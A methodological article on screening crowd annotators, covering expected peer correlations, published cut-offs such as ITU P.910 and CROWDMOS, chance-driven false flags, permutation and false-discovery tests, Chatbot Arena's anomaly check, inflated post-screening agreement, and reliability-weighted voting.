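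The general point is sound, but strictness probably does not explain the zeros. The second model's share still counts differences in strictness as noise, so with randomly assigned workers the two models should give about the same answer. They do so only for transparency, where both give 0.22. Krippendorff's alpha, which also penalises differences in strictness, is between 0.14 and 0.28 for the 18 qualities. The zeros more likely come from a fault in fitting the first model. The figures of 0.12 to 0.30 are still useful, because they indicate how weakly two conscientious people's ratings of something subjective can correlate.

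### The correlation to expect from an honest worker

An honest worker's expected score depends on how well honest workers correlate with each other and on how many peers the team averages. Every worker's ratings are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and r is the correlation between any two honest workers.

The covariance between one worker and the average of k peers is r, because it is the mean of k covariances that all equal r. The variance of the peer average is (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. Dividing the covariance by the square root of that variance gives

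expected correlation = r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

With four peers, this is 0.5 × 2 / √2.5 ≈ 0.63 when r = 0.5, but only 0.1 × 2 / √1.3 ≈ 0.18 when r = 0.1.

| Correlation between two honest workers | 1 peer | 2 peers | 4 peers | 9 peers | Unlimited peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
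| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The first few extra peers raise the expected correlation the most, and no number of peers can raise it above √r, the value in the last column. At that limit the consensus has no noise, and only the worker's own noise lowers the correlation.

Guessers among the peers lower these values, just as they lower kappa. If only h of the k peers are honest and the rest guess, the expected correlation is hr / √(k + h(h − 1)r). With r = 0.5 and two of four peers guessing, an honest worker's expected correlation drops from 0.63 to 1 / √5, or 0.45. A team that sees a typical correlation of 0.45 cannot tell from that number alone whether the task is hard or half the workers are guessing, so it should check for a separate group of scores around zero.

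The cut-off must therefore depend on the task and the number of peers. In a study with r = 0.5 and four peers, a cut-off of 0.25 is well below the honest workers' average of 0.63. In a study with r = 0.1, the same cut-off is above the honest workers' average, and most of the people it removes may be doing the job properly. In Müller and colleagues' study, with about four peers per transcript, an honest worker would average about 0.21 on humanness and 0.44 on accuracy. Each worker also rated only nine transcripts, and with so few, luck alone moves a guesser's correlation by about 0.35 in either direction.

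A team can estimate r from its own data by taking the median worker's correlation and solving the formula for r. For example, a median of 0.40 with four peers implies an r of about 0.27. The median is better than the mean because a few guessers barely change it. The team can then calculate the correlation to expect from workers with two peers or nine, instead of judging them all by the same number.

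### Cut-offs in use

*CROWDMOS* (2011) introduced free tools for running listening tests on MTurk. "MOS" stands for mean opinion score, the average rating listeners give a system. Its screening rule averages each worker's ratings for each system, correlates those averages with the averages across all workers, and rejects any worker whose correlation is below 0.25. The paper describes this cutoff as arbitrary.

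Averaging by system removes a lot of noise, so honest workers should score much higher than they would item by item. But the correlation then has only as many data points as there are systems. With six systems, nearly a third of guessers would score above 0.25 by chance. The rule also tests whether a worker ranks the systems as everyone else does, which is awkward in a study meant to find out how people rank them.

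Ren, Ortega and colleagues (2023), in *VEATIC*, used leave-one-out correlation to check 192 people who had tracked the emotions of characters in 124 silent video clips. Observers moved a mouse over a grid to show how pleasant and how intense a character's feelings were, and the grid flashed if they stopped moving for ten seconds. The team correlated each person's ratings with the consensus of the others for each video and set a cutoff of 0.2. Only one person fell below it, and the team kept them to avoid losing a legitimate alternative reading of the scenes.

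That decision was reasonable, because one low score among 192 people can do little harm to the averages, and people can reasonably disagree about the emotions in a silent clip. However, the check is less demanding than it might seem from the 257,601 frames. Ratings change slowly from one frame to the next, so a short clip contains only a few independent movements, and a drifting mouse can follow the consensus for a while by accident.

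The strictest of these rules comes from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications standards. An annex to its *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023), known as P.910, covers screening viewers by Pearson correlation, either clip by clip or by both clip and type of processing. As Viola and Janowski describe the clip-by-clip rule, the researcher correlates each viewer's scores with the mean of all viewers' scores, discards a viewer who falls below 0.75, and recomputes the mean, repeating until no viewer falls below that threshold. ITU approved a new edition in July 2026 but has so far released it only to registered users, so the published rule is the one from the earlier editions.

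The mean in the P.910 rule includes the viewer's own scores. In a laboratory panel of 24 people with r = 0.5, this raises a guesser's expected correlation only from 0 to 0.06. With five workers per item, the expected correlation rises to 0.30, or to 0.40 if r is only 0.1. A guesser in a small crowdsourced study could then pass the cutoffs in both *CROWDMOS* and *VEATIC*. Anyone who applies the P.910 rule to crowd work should leave out the worker's own ratings.

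The 0.75 threshold makes sense for the material P.910 covers, because the clips range from pristine to badly degraded and viewers largely agree about which are which. NTIA's *subject screening*, an overview by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, notes that the thresholds suit one type of test, in which viewers give each clip a single rating on a labelled scale. It adds that a threshold as low as 0.30 would probably remove only people who had not understood the task.

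With subjective ratings, however, if honest workers correlate with each other at r = 0.3, their correlation with the mean of their peers cannot average more than 0.55, no matter how many peers there are, so most would fail the 0.75 threshold. The P.910 loop would keep removing people until two or three were left. It would stop there mainly because each person's own ratings then made up a third or a half of the mean.

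The next table lists the correlation between two honest workers at which their expected score would equal the cutoff. At that correlation, about half of the honest workers would fail, so a study needs one well above it.

| Cut-off | Used in | r at which honest workers average the cut, 4 peers | Same, unlimited peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Ren and colleagues | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | *CROWDMOS*, on averages per system | 0.15 | 0.06 |
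| 0.55 | *Generative Action Tell-Tales* | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | P.910 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

A second ITU screening rule, from *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), known as BT.500, does not use correlation. For each clip, the researcher computes the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. A score is extreme if it is at least two standard deviations from the mean, or about 4.5 if the scores are far from a bell-shaped distribution. The researcher rejects a viewer if more than 5% of their scores are extreme and those extreme scores fall fairly evenly above and below the mean. The second condition protects viewers who are strict or lenient, since their extreme scores are all on one side.

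Viola and Janowski compared the two rules on simulated viewers, because nobody knows for certain which real viewers were paying attention. They generated scores from their model of quality, bias and noise, made some viewers answer at random, and found that the correlation rule detected them better. The BT.500 rule also cannot flag anyone in crowdsourced studies with five or fewer workers per item. An outlier inflates the standard deviation, so none of five scores can be more than 1.79 standard deviations from the mean.

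### Person-total correlation in surveys

Survey researchers use nearly the same statistic, called person-total correlation, to find careless respondents and bots. They correlate each person's answers with the average answer to each question. This works because people tend to agree with some statements more than others. Most people agree that they try to be kind and disagree that they enjoy hurting others, while a random clicker agrees with both equally often.

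*Methods for the detection of carelessly invalid responses in survey data* (Curran, 2016) reviews this method alongside about a dozen others, including checks of response times and of long runs of identical answers. Careless respondents make up an estimated 10% or so of a typical sample. Curran recommends applying several methods in sequence, because they catch different people. Being caught by one method can even make a respondent less likely to be caught by another. For example, a check for long runs catches someone who keeps giving the same answer, but a check for erratic answers would miss them.

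Person-total correlation detects simulated bots well. *Detecting computer-generated random responding in online questionnaires* (2020) mixed three samples of roughly 2,000 people with simulated random answers to yes/no questions, which made up 5% to 50% of the data. Person-total correlation was among the best three of the seven detection statistics compared, as it had been in an earlier study of questions with rating scales. *Supervised Classes, Unsupervised Mixing Proportions* (Ilagan and Falk, 2022) cites areas under the curve above 95% for the best statistics, meaning that a randomly chosen bot looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen person more than 95% of the time. These bots picked every answer at random, which makes them the easiest guessers to catch, and a person who stops reading halfway through would be harder to detect.

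Ilagan and Falk argue that no single cut-off works for every sample, because the best one depends on how many bots are in it. In their example, a hypothetical statistic has an area under the curve of 96%, and a cut-off that keeps 95% of people removes about 80% of bots. If 100 of 1,000 respondents are bots, about 20 bots remain among 855 people. If 900 are bots, 176 remain with only 95 people, so most of the remaining sample is still bots. They also warn that bots can distort the average answers so much that real people become the outliers. Their method estimates the share of bots from the data and adjusts the cut-off accordingly.

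Person-total correlation can be misleading when a study asks several questions about each item. Suppose workers rate transcripts for both ease of use and rapport, and nearly all transcripts get a 4 for the first and a 2 for the second. If the researcher pools both questions, the ratings of a worker who enters 4 and 2 every time without opening a transcript will correlate strongly with the peer averages, because the correlation mostly reflects the difference between the two questions' typical ratings. Computing the correlation separately for each question avoids the problem, as does subtracting each question's average rating before pooling.

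Pooling also adds less evidence than it seems to. Müller and colleagues found that many of their 18 qualities moved together, as if workers had formed one overall impression and repeated it. So a worker's 162 ratings of nine transcripts provide much less evidence than 162 independent judgments would.

### Clearly negative correlations

A slightly negative correlation, like a slightly negative kappa, is weak evidence of anything. A strongly negative one over enough items usually means that the worker reversed the scale. Such a worker's expected correlation is the negative of an honest worker's. With four peers, that is −0.63 if honest workers correlate with each other at r = 0.5, but only −0.18 if r = 0.1, which a guesser could easily get by chance. A team can therefore recognise reversed scales only in studies where honest workers correlate well with their peers.

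A misread question has a similar effect, but often on only part of the data. Someone who takes "rate the errors in this summary" to mean "rate how free of errors it is" will correlate negatively with the other workers on that question and positively on the rest. A worker with an interest in one of the systems might also sabotage the ratings, and should then disagree mostly on items that involve that system. Genuine minority taste can produce the same pattern, so the team should look at the ratings, and preferably ask the worker, before deciding. A planted bad item, such as a nonsensical transcript, also helps, because a worker with a reversed scale will give it the top rating, while a guesser could give it any rating.

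Workers who reverse the scale are worth finding early because they distort the consensus more than guessers do. If honest workers correlate with each other at r = 0.5, an honest worker's expected correlation with the mean of four honest peers is 0.63. Replacing one of those peers with a guesser lowers it to 0.57, and replacing one with a worker who reverses the scale lowers it to 0.50.

Some agreement measures produce negative scores for a different reason. *Knowing Your Annotator* (Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023) treated any negative score as a sign of an unreliable worker. The study included 10 trained researchers and students from the University of Malta and the best 10 of 25 recruited MTurk workers. Participants first used a mouse wheel to track the brightness of a green screen and the pitch of a tone, where the right answer was known. They then used it to record how engaging 30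 one-minute gameplay videos were from moment to moment.

The team scored each person by signed differential agreement, which measures how often two traces move in the same direction. It is 1 if they always do, 0 if they do half the time and −1 if they never do. For the gameplay videos, the team compared each person's trace with the median trace of the other four people in the same group who had watched the same videos. The Malta group averaged 0.30 and the MTurk workers −0.26. All ten MTurk workers scored below zero, both on the videos and on the two tests.

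The MTurk workers seem to have performed at chance level, whether from inattention, slow reactions or poor equipment, and probably had not turned the wheel the wrong way. A trace can go up, go down or stay flat, and if all three are equally common, someone turning the wheel at random matches the reference a third of the time and scores −0.33. The MTurk workers averaged −0.30 for brightness and −0.34 for pitch, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.00 on both. Since random turning also produces a negative score on this measure, a negative score cannot distinguish guessing from reversal.

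The gameplay scores have a second weakness. Each MTurk worker was scored against four other MTurk workers who were probably no better, so a careful worker in that group would also have scored badly.

Barthet and colleagues report that the brightness and pitch tests correctly predicted whether a person would be reliable on the videos for 16 of the 20 people. Those 16 were all ten MTurk workers, who failed both tests, and only 6 of the 10 Malta annotators. Trusting everyone in the Malta group and no one from MTurk would have been right for 19 of the 20. Barthet and colleagues call for more work on where to set the threshold.

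## How many flagged workers are flagged by chance

A kappa or correlation based on a few dozen items is partly due to chance, so some guessers score above zero and some workers who did the task properly score below it. How many of each there are depends on how many items a worker judged and how well honest workers agree with the reference.

### How far luck moves a score

The standard error of a statistic is its typical distance from the true value. With two labels, kappa is twice the covariance divided by 1 − p_e, and a guesser's true covariance is zero. Over n items, the measured covariance has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q) / n), where p and q are the worker's and the reference's shares of label A. For a guesser, then,

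standard error of kappa = 2√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)) / ((1 − p_e)√n)

With two labels, if a guesser uses each label as often as the reference does, the standard error of the guesser's kappa is 1/√n, where n is the number of items. That is 0.22 for 20 items and 0.10 for 100. With five equally common labels, the standard error is half as large. A guesser's correlation with the consensus has a standard error of 1/√(n − 1), almost the same as that of kappa with two labels.

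Honest workers' scores vary about as much as random guessers' scores. *Sample-Size Calculations for Cohen's Kappa* (Cantor, 1996) tabulates the standard error of kappa for two labels. At a true kappa of 0.2, it is 0.98/√n when the labels are balanced and 1.41/√n when one label makes up only 10% of both raters' answers. A dominant label therefore makes honest workers' scores noisier as well as lower.

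*Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, 1969) corrected Cohen's original formulas for the standard error of kappa, and many programs use the corrected versions. It gives one formula for raters whose labels are unrelated and another for raters who agree to some extent. In its example of 200 cases and three categories, the standard error for unrelated raters is 0.056, while Cohen's 1960 formula gave 0.067.

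Comparing the worker with several peers on each item reduces the noise, but by less than it would if the peers' answers were uncorrelated. If k peers judge all n items and any two of them correlate at r, the standard error of a guesser's average kappa is √((1 + (k − 1)r) / (kn)). In the chatbot study, with 30 items and four peers who are each right 80% of the time (r = 0.36), the standard error is 0.13, compared with 0.18 for one peer and 0.09 if the 120 comparisons were independent. The 120 comparisons give the same precision as about 58 independent ones.

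### A study with 200 workers

A guesser's kappa is about as likely to be negative as positive, so a rule that flags every worker below zero catches about half of the guessers, however many items they judge. More items bring guessers' scores closer to zero and keep honest workers from scoring below it.

Suppose a study has 200 workers, of whom 20 guess and 180 are honest with a true kappa of 0.2. Both labels are equally common, and p_e is 0.5 for everyone. Kappa is then twice the share of matching labels minus one, so it is negative when the worker matches the reference on fewer than half the items. A guesser matches each item with probability 0.5 and an honest worker with probability 0.6. With 20 items, the chances of at most 9 matches are

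guesser: Σ C(20, m) × 0.5^20 for m = 0 to 9, which is 0.412

honest worker: Σ C(20, m) × 0.6^m × 0.4^(20 − m) for m = 0 to 9, which is 0.128

Here C(20, m) is the number of ways to choose which m of the 20 items match. Multiplying by 20 guessers and 180 honest workers gives about 8 and 23 flags. The same sums for other numbers of items give:

| Items per worker | Guessers below zero (of 20) | Honest workers below zero (of 180) | Share of flags that are false |
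|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.2 | 23.0 | 74% |
| 50 | 8.9 | 10.3 | 54% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.0 | 25% |
| 200 | 9.4 | 0.3 | 3% |

With 20 items, about three-quarters of the flagged workers are honest. Flagging workers who score at or below zero, instead of only those below zero, raises that share. It flags 12 guessers instead of 8, but 44 honest workers instead of 23.

The calculation assumes that a worker's matches on different items are independent, that labels are balanced and that all honest workers are equally good. The last assumption is the least realistic. If half of the honest workers have a kappa of 0.1 and the other half 0.3, the average is still 0.2, but with 100 items, about 12 honest workers fall below zero instead of 3. Most of them are from the weaker half, who are doing the task but are not very good at it.

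Comparing each worker with more peers reduces the number of honest workers flagged by chance. If the kappa between two honest workers is 0.2, correlating each worker with the average of four peers raises an honest worker's expected score to 0.32. Roughly 16 honest workers then score below zero with 20 items, and probably none with 100. Flagging workers who score below zero still misses half of the guessers.

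Catching more guessers requires a threshold above zero, which flags many honest workers unless there are many items. With 100 items, a threshold of 0.1 catches 16 of the 20 guessers but also flags 24 honest workers. With 400 items, the same threshold catches 19 or 20 guessers and flags about 3 honest workers.

### Estimating the number of guessers from the negative scores

The number of negative scores also gives an estimate of how many workers are guessing. If only guessers score below zero and half of them do, the number of guessers is twice the number of negative scores. In the 200-worker study with 100 items, about 12 workers score below zero, so the estimate is about 24, close to the true 20. With 20 items, 31 workers score below zero and the estimate is 62.

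Doubling is valid when three conditions hold:

- Honest workers almost never fall below zero. This requires their typical kappa to be about three standard errors above it, which takes about 225 items per worker if that kappa is 0.2, or 70 if it is 0.36.
- Guessers' scores are centred on zero. They are not if the consensus includes the worker's own vote.
- Few workers reverse the scale, because nearly all of those score below zero and doubling counts each of them twice.

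Honest workers and reversed scales push the doubled count up, so it is best read as a rough upper limit on the number of guessers. It is most useful when it is small. If a study has plenty of items per worker and no worker scores below zero, it probably has fewer than five guessers, because five guessers would all score zero or higher only about one time in 25.

When honest workers do fall below zero, the team can subtract the expected number of them. If a guesser falls below zero with probability a and an honest worker with probability b, then among N workers

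number of guessers ≈ (negative scores − N × b) / (a − b)

With 20 items, this gives (31.2 − 200 × 0.128) / (0.412 − 0.128), or about 20, which is the correct number. But the count of negative scores varies from study to study, and the division magnifies that variation. The estimate has a standard error of about 18 with 20 items and about 6 with 100. With 20 items per worker, the negative scores therefore give almost no information about how many people guessed.

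### "No better than guessing" and "worse than an honest worker"

A team that flags a worker for a low kappa might mean either that the worker's answers look like guesses or that the worker is worse than a typical honest worker. Each claim needs its own significance test, which starts from an assumption and gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the assumption is true. Researchers commonly reject the assumption when the p-value is below 0.05.

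One test assumes that the worker is guessing, and the worker passes if their kappa is too high for a guesser. A worker who doesn't pass may still be honest. With 20 items, passing at the 0.05 level takes at least 15 matches, and only 13% of honest workers with a true kappa of 0.2 manage that. A team that removed everyone who didn't pass would lose 157 of the 180 honest workers.

The other test assumes the worker is a typical honest worker and checks whether their kappa is too low for that to be plausible. The team first has to estimate the typical kappa, for example from the median worker. With 20 items and a typical kappa of 0.2, a worker fails with 7 or fewer matches. A worker passes when there is too little evidence against them, even if they are guessing.

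| Result at the 0.05 level | Honest, 20 items | Guesser, 20 items | Honest, 100 items | Guesser, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than guessing | 13% | 2% | 62% | 4% |
| Neither test decides | 85% | 85% | 34% | 34% |
| Worse than a typical honest worker | 2% | 13% | 4% | 62% |

With 20 items, the tests leave 85% of both groups undecided. The team should label those workers undecided instead of choosing whichever test gives the answer it wants. It should withhold pay only with evidence that the worker did badly, though a team with plenty of spare data may reasonably keep only workers it has cleared. With a model that pulls small-sample estimates toward the average, the team can use the undecided workers' answers without judging each worker.

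Cantor's sample-size formula gives the number of items a study needs. To clear 80% of honest workers while clearing only 5% of guessers, with balanced labels, each worker must judge about

n = ((1.645 + 0.842√(1 − κ²)) / κ)²

items, where κ is the honest workers' true kappa.

| Honest workers' kappa | Items needed per worker |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 620 |
| 0.2 | 150 |
| 0.36 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 23 |

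The top rows matter for open-ended questions. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, had four computer science students judge chatbots' answers to subjective questions, with clear guidelines and unlimited time. Fleiss's kappa for the 20 combinations of chatbot pair and quality judged ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, and it was negative for five of them. Hardly any study of such tasks has enough items per worker to tell careful people from guessers.

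### The permutation test

The formulas assume balanced labels or large samples. A permutation test avoids both assumptions by building the guessers' distribution from the worker's own answers:

1. Compute the worker's kappa or correlation with the leave-one-out consensus.
2. Shuffle the worker's answers across the items that the worker judged, leaving the peers' answers in place. The worker keeps the same label frequencies, but any connection between answers and items disappears.
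3. Compute the statistic again on the shuffled answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 9,999.
5. Count the shuffles that score at least as high as the real answers, add 1, and divide by 10,000. This is the p-value for the assumption that the worker guesses.

The worker from the speech example rated only six samples, but their ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with the peer average. There are 180 distinct ways to arrange the ratings (4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 3) over the six samples. Only two reach 0.93, the real one and the one that swaps the ratings of the two samples with the same peer average. The p-value is 2/180, or 0.011, so six samples are enough to reject random guessing when the agreement is that strong.

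The worker who judged 50 chatbot pairs agreed with the reference on 64% of them, for a kappa of 0.26. Shuffled answers reach that kappa 5.8% of the time, so the result just misses significance at the 0.05 level.

If four peers judged each item, the team should shuffle the worker's 30 answers and recompute all 120 comparisons. Shuffling the 120 comparisons separately would treat each judgment as four independent ones and make the p-values too small. If workers answered several questions about each item, the team should shuffle within each question. If a worker gave the same answer every time, every shuffle gives the same data, so the p-value is 1. This is the right result because the worker's answers contain no information.

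### Testing many workers at once

A test at the 0.05 level wrongly flags up to 5% of honest workers on average. In a study with 200 honest workers and no guessers, that is up to 10 people. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of workers, which here gives 0.00025. This makes even one false flag unlikely, but it would also let almost every guesser through.

A common compromise is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, published in 1995. To keep the rate at or below q among m workers, the researcher:

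1. computes a p-value for each worker;
2. sorts the p-values from smallest to largest;
3. finds the largest rank i at which the p-value is at most q × i / m;
4. flags the workers at ranks 1 to i.

With 200 workers and q = 10%, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0005 to justify flagging a worker on its own, while the twentieth smallest only has to be at most 0.01. The procedure is therefore more lenient when there is more evidence of bad workers.

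In the 200-worker study with 100 items each, applying the procedure to the test for "worse than a typical honest worker" flags about four people, nearly all of them guessers, and misses the other 16 guessers. With 400 items each, it flags about 19 guessers and 2 honest workers. The procedure limits the share of mistakes among flagged workers but cannot make up for missing data. If the team instead uses p-values for the hypothesis that a worker is guessing, the procedure identifies workers to clear, and the 10% limit applies to the share of guessers among them. The standard guarantee also assumes independent p-values, but they are only approximately independent when workers are each other's peers.

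### False discovery control for position bias

*False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to workers who favour the left or right answer in side-by-side comparisons. Its model treats each answer as the sum of the difference in quality between the two items, the worker's position bias, and noise. For most workers the bias should be zero.

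An adapted version of the knockoff filter helps decide whose estimated bias is real. For every worker, it adds a fake variable that has the same statistical relationships to the rest of the data as the worker's real one but no effect on the answers. The model then adds variables in order of strength, strongest first. If a worker's real variable enters well before its fake counterpart, the bias is probably genuine. The number of fake variables that enter before their real counterparts indicates how many false flags to expect at any cut-off.

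In simulations with 100 unbiased and 50 biased workers, the target false discovery rate was 10%. The actual rate was between 10% and 13%, and the filter found 48 to 50 of the biased workers. Each simulated worker judged all 120 possible pairs of 16 items, which is more than most crowd workers judge.

Xu and colleagues also applied the filter to four real datasets. It flagged 17 of 94 people who compared the ages of faces, 6 of 346 who compared the difficulty of texts, and 36 of 340 who compared universities. For one reference image in a picture-quality study, it flagged 20 people, 13 of whom had always chosen the left button, which the study's web page selected by default.

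They argue that a simple limit on the share of left clicks would not do the same job. In the text study, two workers had each chosen left six times out of six. The filter flagged the one who matched the overall ranking on three of the six comparisons but not the one who matched it on five. The distinction is sensible, but six comparisons are very little evidence for either decision, since someone guessing at random would match at least five of six 11% of the time. In the university study, the filter flagged people who had made only one, two or three comparisons. False discovery control limits mistakes across the whole list, so researchers should not treat every flagged worker as proven to be guessing, especially when deciding whom to pay.

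The filter also has nothing to say about guessers who click left and right equally often, because their position bias is zero.

### Chatbot Arena's test for anomalous users

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a prompt, read two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Visitors write their own prompts, so no two judge the same item and kappa can't be computed. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a substitute that compares each vote with earlier votes on the same pair of models.

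For every vote, the test calculates a p-value, which is the share of earlier votes on that pair that were at least as high as the new one, counting the new vote itself. After j votes, it combines the p-values using Fisher's standard method, adding up −2 × log(p-value) and comparing the total with a chi-squared distribution with 2j degrees of freedom. It does this at five random points within the first 100 votes, so that users cannot time their behaviour, and divides the significance level α by five to allow for the repeated checks. *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, uses the same formula.

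The Arena team tried the test on 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 normal users with at least 50 votes each.

| Level | Anomalous users flagged | Normal users flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 13 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 93% |
| α = 0.3 | 21 of 25 | 8 of 25 | 72% |

*Chatbot Arena* reports a true positive rate of 90%, but that figure matches the last column, the share of flags that were correct. The test caught 52% of anomalous users at the stricter level and 84% at the looser one. The difference matters because the share of correct flags depends on how common anomalous users are, and the trial had as many anomalous as normal users. If only one user in ten were anomalous, about 59% of flags would be correct at the stricter level and about 23% at the looser one.

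The formula is also poorly suited to detecting guessers. If votes are coded 1 for one model and 0 for the other, every vote of 0 gets a p-value of 1 and adds nothing to the total. In an evenly matched pair, a vote of 1 gets a p-value of about 0.5 and adds 1.39. After 50 votes on such pairs, a guesser has a total of about 35 and someone who votes 1 every time has 69, but a flag at α = 0.1 requires 131. The test can catch a user who keeps voting for models that rarely win, so it is more useful against vote-rigging than against guessing. The users it flagged in the trial must have voted that way, or the site's code must have differed from the published formula.

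### Two studies from 2026

Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Features*, screened students who matched phrases in car adverts, such as "heated seats", to entries in the manufacturer's list of features, choosing from about 16 options for each phrase. The team first had a language model, Gemini, redo all 5,440 records. The team's preregistered rule was to remove an annotator only if they agreed poorly with both Gemini and their peers.

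The rule flagged nobody, because only 108 tasks had been done by two or more people. Those tasks produced 118 pairs of answers across 40 annotator identities, or about six comparisons per identity. Requiring two kinds of evidence is a sound safeguard, but with so little overlap the rule could hardly have removed anyone. The team could have learned this in advance by simulating a few bad annotators under the planned assignment.

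It then removed two identities on the model's evidence alone. One was a pilot session with a kappa of 0.03 on 6 records, and the other was an annotator with a kappa of 0.23 on 24 records. Kappa between humans was 0.64. Kappa here counts a yes/no decision for every option, so 24 records contain roughly 380 decisions. With that many decisions, the annotator is clearly worse than a typical one but clearly better than a guesser, though decisions within a record are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger than the count suggests. The pilot session's kappa is based on only about seven correct links.

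Ventirozos and colleagues report that the records show both annotators habitually linking groups of unrelated features. For example, one matched "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather steering wheel. These links indicate that the annotators misunderstood the task, as the team concludes, and they justify the removals better than either kappa does.

In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) tested how well six AI models judge other models' answers, using six volunteer colleagues as the human reference. Everyone judged the same 120 pairs of answers, choosing one answer or a tie. One volunteer agreed with the other five at a rate of 0.49, while those five agreed with each other at 0.56, so the researchers dropped that volunteer.

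The excluded person was almost certainly not guessing. If the rates are shares of identical verdicts, people who guessed with the group's label frequencies, including 23% ties, would agree about 35% of the time. The gap of 0.07 is weak evidence that this person was worse than the rest. The 120 pairs came from only 20 prompts, so they contain less information than 120 separate questions would. If each person's average agreement has a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04, which seems plausible, the lowest of six equally good people would fall at least this far below the others by chance between about one time in ten and nearly one time in three.

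The team published the annotations, so anyone can run a better test. The test shuffles which person gave which set of verdicts on each prompt, then finds the person who agrees least with the others and measures the gap. Repeating this many times shows how large the gap tends to be when all six people are equally good. Excluding one person probably did little harm to the main result. On pairs where both the judge and the human chose a side, the AI judge DiffusionGemma came first with either five or six people, although the middle of the ranking changed.

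### Why agreement looks better after screening

Many papers remove the workers who agree least with their peers and then report the agreement among those who remain. That figure is too high because it includes the chance agreements that helped some workers avoid removal.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 200 workers guess. Each judges 20 items, and the team compares their answers with a fixed reference and keeps everyone with a kappa of at least 0.2. About 50 workers pass by luck. Their average kappa is 0.29, which counts as fair agreement on the Landis and Koch scale, although their true kappa is zero.

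Removing workers whose measured kappa is below zero raises the average kappa of those who remain, even if all the workers are equally good. This bias is smaller when workers are honest than when they guess. If 200 workers all have a true kappa of 0.2, those who remain average 0.25 with 20 items and 0.204 with 100.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025), a study of systems that answer questions from a fixed set of documents, used the kind of loop that produces this bias. Ten annotators rated 300 answers for relevance and 300 for correctness. Following a registered plan, the researchers removed an annotator with low average agreement, recomputed everyone's average, and repeated this until nobody was below 0.20. Seven annotators remained for relevance and six for correctness. With two annotators per answer, each person rated about 60 answers and shared about seven with any one colleague, if the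 answers were spread evenly. Registering the rule prevented the researchers from choosing a convenient cut-off afterwards, but the remaining annotators' agreement is still biased upward. The researchers also published the results with nobody excluded, so readers can see how much the screening mattered.

Replacing the removed labels can add a further bias. Ventirozos and colleagues replaced the 30 records of their two removed annotators with Gemini's answers, and agreement between the humans and Gemini rose from 0.687 to 0.693. The replaced records agree with Gemini perfectly because they are its answers. They make up about 0.55% of the data, so raising their kappa from about 0.19 to 1 would add roughly 0.0045, most of the increase. Agreement between humans, which the replacement could not inflate in this way, did not change.

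The TREC run had a similar problem, because accepted workers' judgments were bound to match the consensus more often than rejected workers' judgments.

The remedy is to measure agreement on items that played no part in the screening:

1. Split the items at random into two halves, A and B, keeping related items together, such as all pairs from the same prompt.
2. Score the workers on half A and remove those who fail.
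3. Measure the agreement of the remaining workers on half B.
4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results.

In the study where everyone guesses, the workers who pass the screening on half A do no better than chance on half B, so their measured agreement there is about zero. If the screening removes real guessers, it produces a genuine rise in agreement on half B.

Splitting leaves fewer items for judging each worker, so screening on half the data makes more mistakes. A team can limit the loss by holding out a tenth of the items at a time and rotating through all ten parts. The team can then use all the items to decide whom to remove, and report the held-out agreement as an estimate of how well the screening method works.

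## Weighting workers by estimated reliability instead of removing them

Removing a worker discards all of their answers, and when each worker judges only a few items, many of the removed workers are honest. The alternative is to keep everyone and give more weight to the votes of workers who seem more reliable.

### The best weight for a two-way vote

Suppose the two labels are equally common, the workers make their mistakes independently, and the team knows each worker's accuracy p. Before anyone votes on a pair of chatbot answers, the odds that the left one is better are 1 to 1. A worker who is right 80% of the time is four times as likely to pick left if it really is better, so a vote for left makes the odds 4 to 1. Every further vote multiplies the odds in the same way. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best rule is to add up the votes with the weight

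weight = log(p / (1 − p))

Nitzan and Paroush published this rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman illustrate it in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984) with five people who are right 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60% of the time. A simple majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than following either of the best two alone, but the weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. It follows the best two when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't.

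| Accuracy p | Kappa with the true label | Weight | Twice kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9 | 2.94 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.39 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.4 | −0.85 | −0.8 |

A worker who guesses at random gets a weight of zero, so their votes have no effect and nobody has to flag them. A worker who is right only 30% of the time gets a negative weight, which turns each of their votes into a vote for the other answer. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025), which applies the rule to combining the outputs of AI models, makes the same point about an expert who is consistently wrong.

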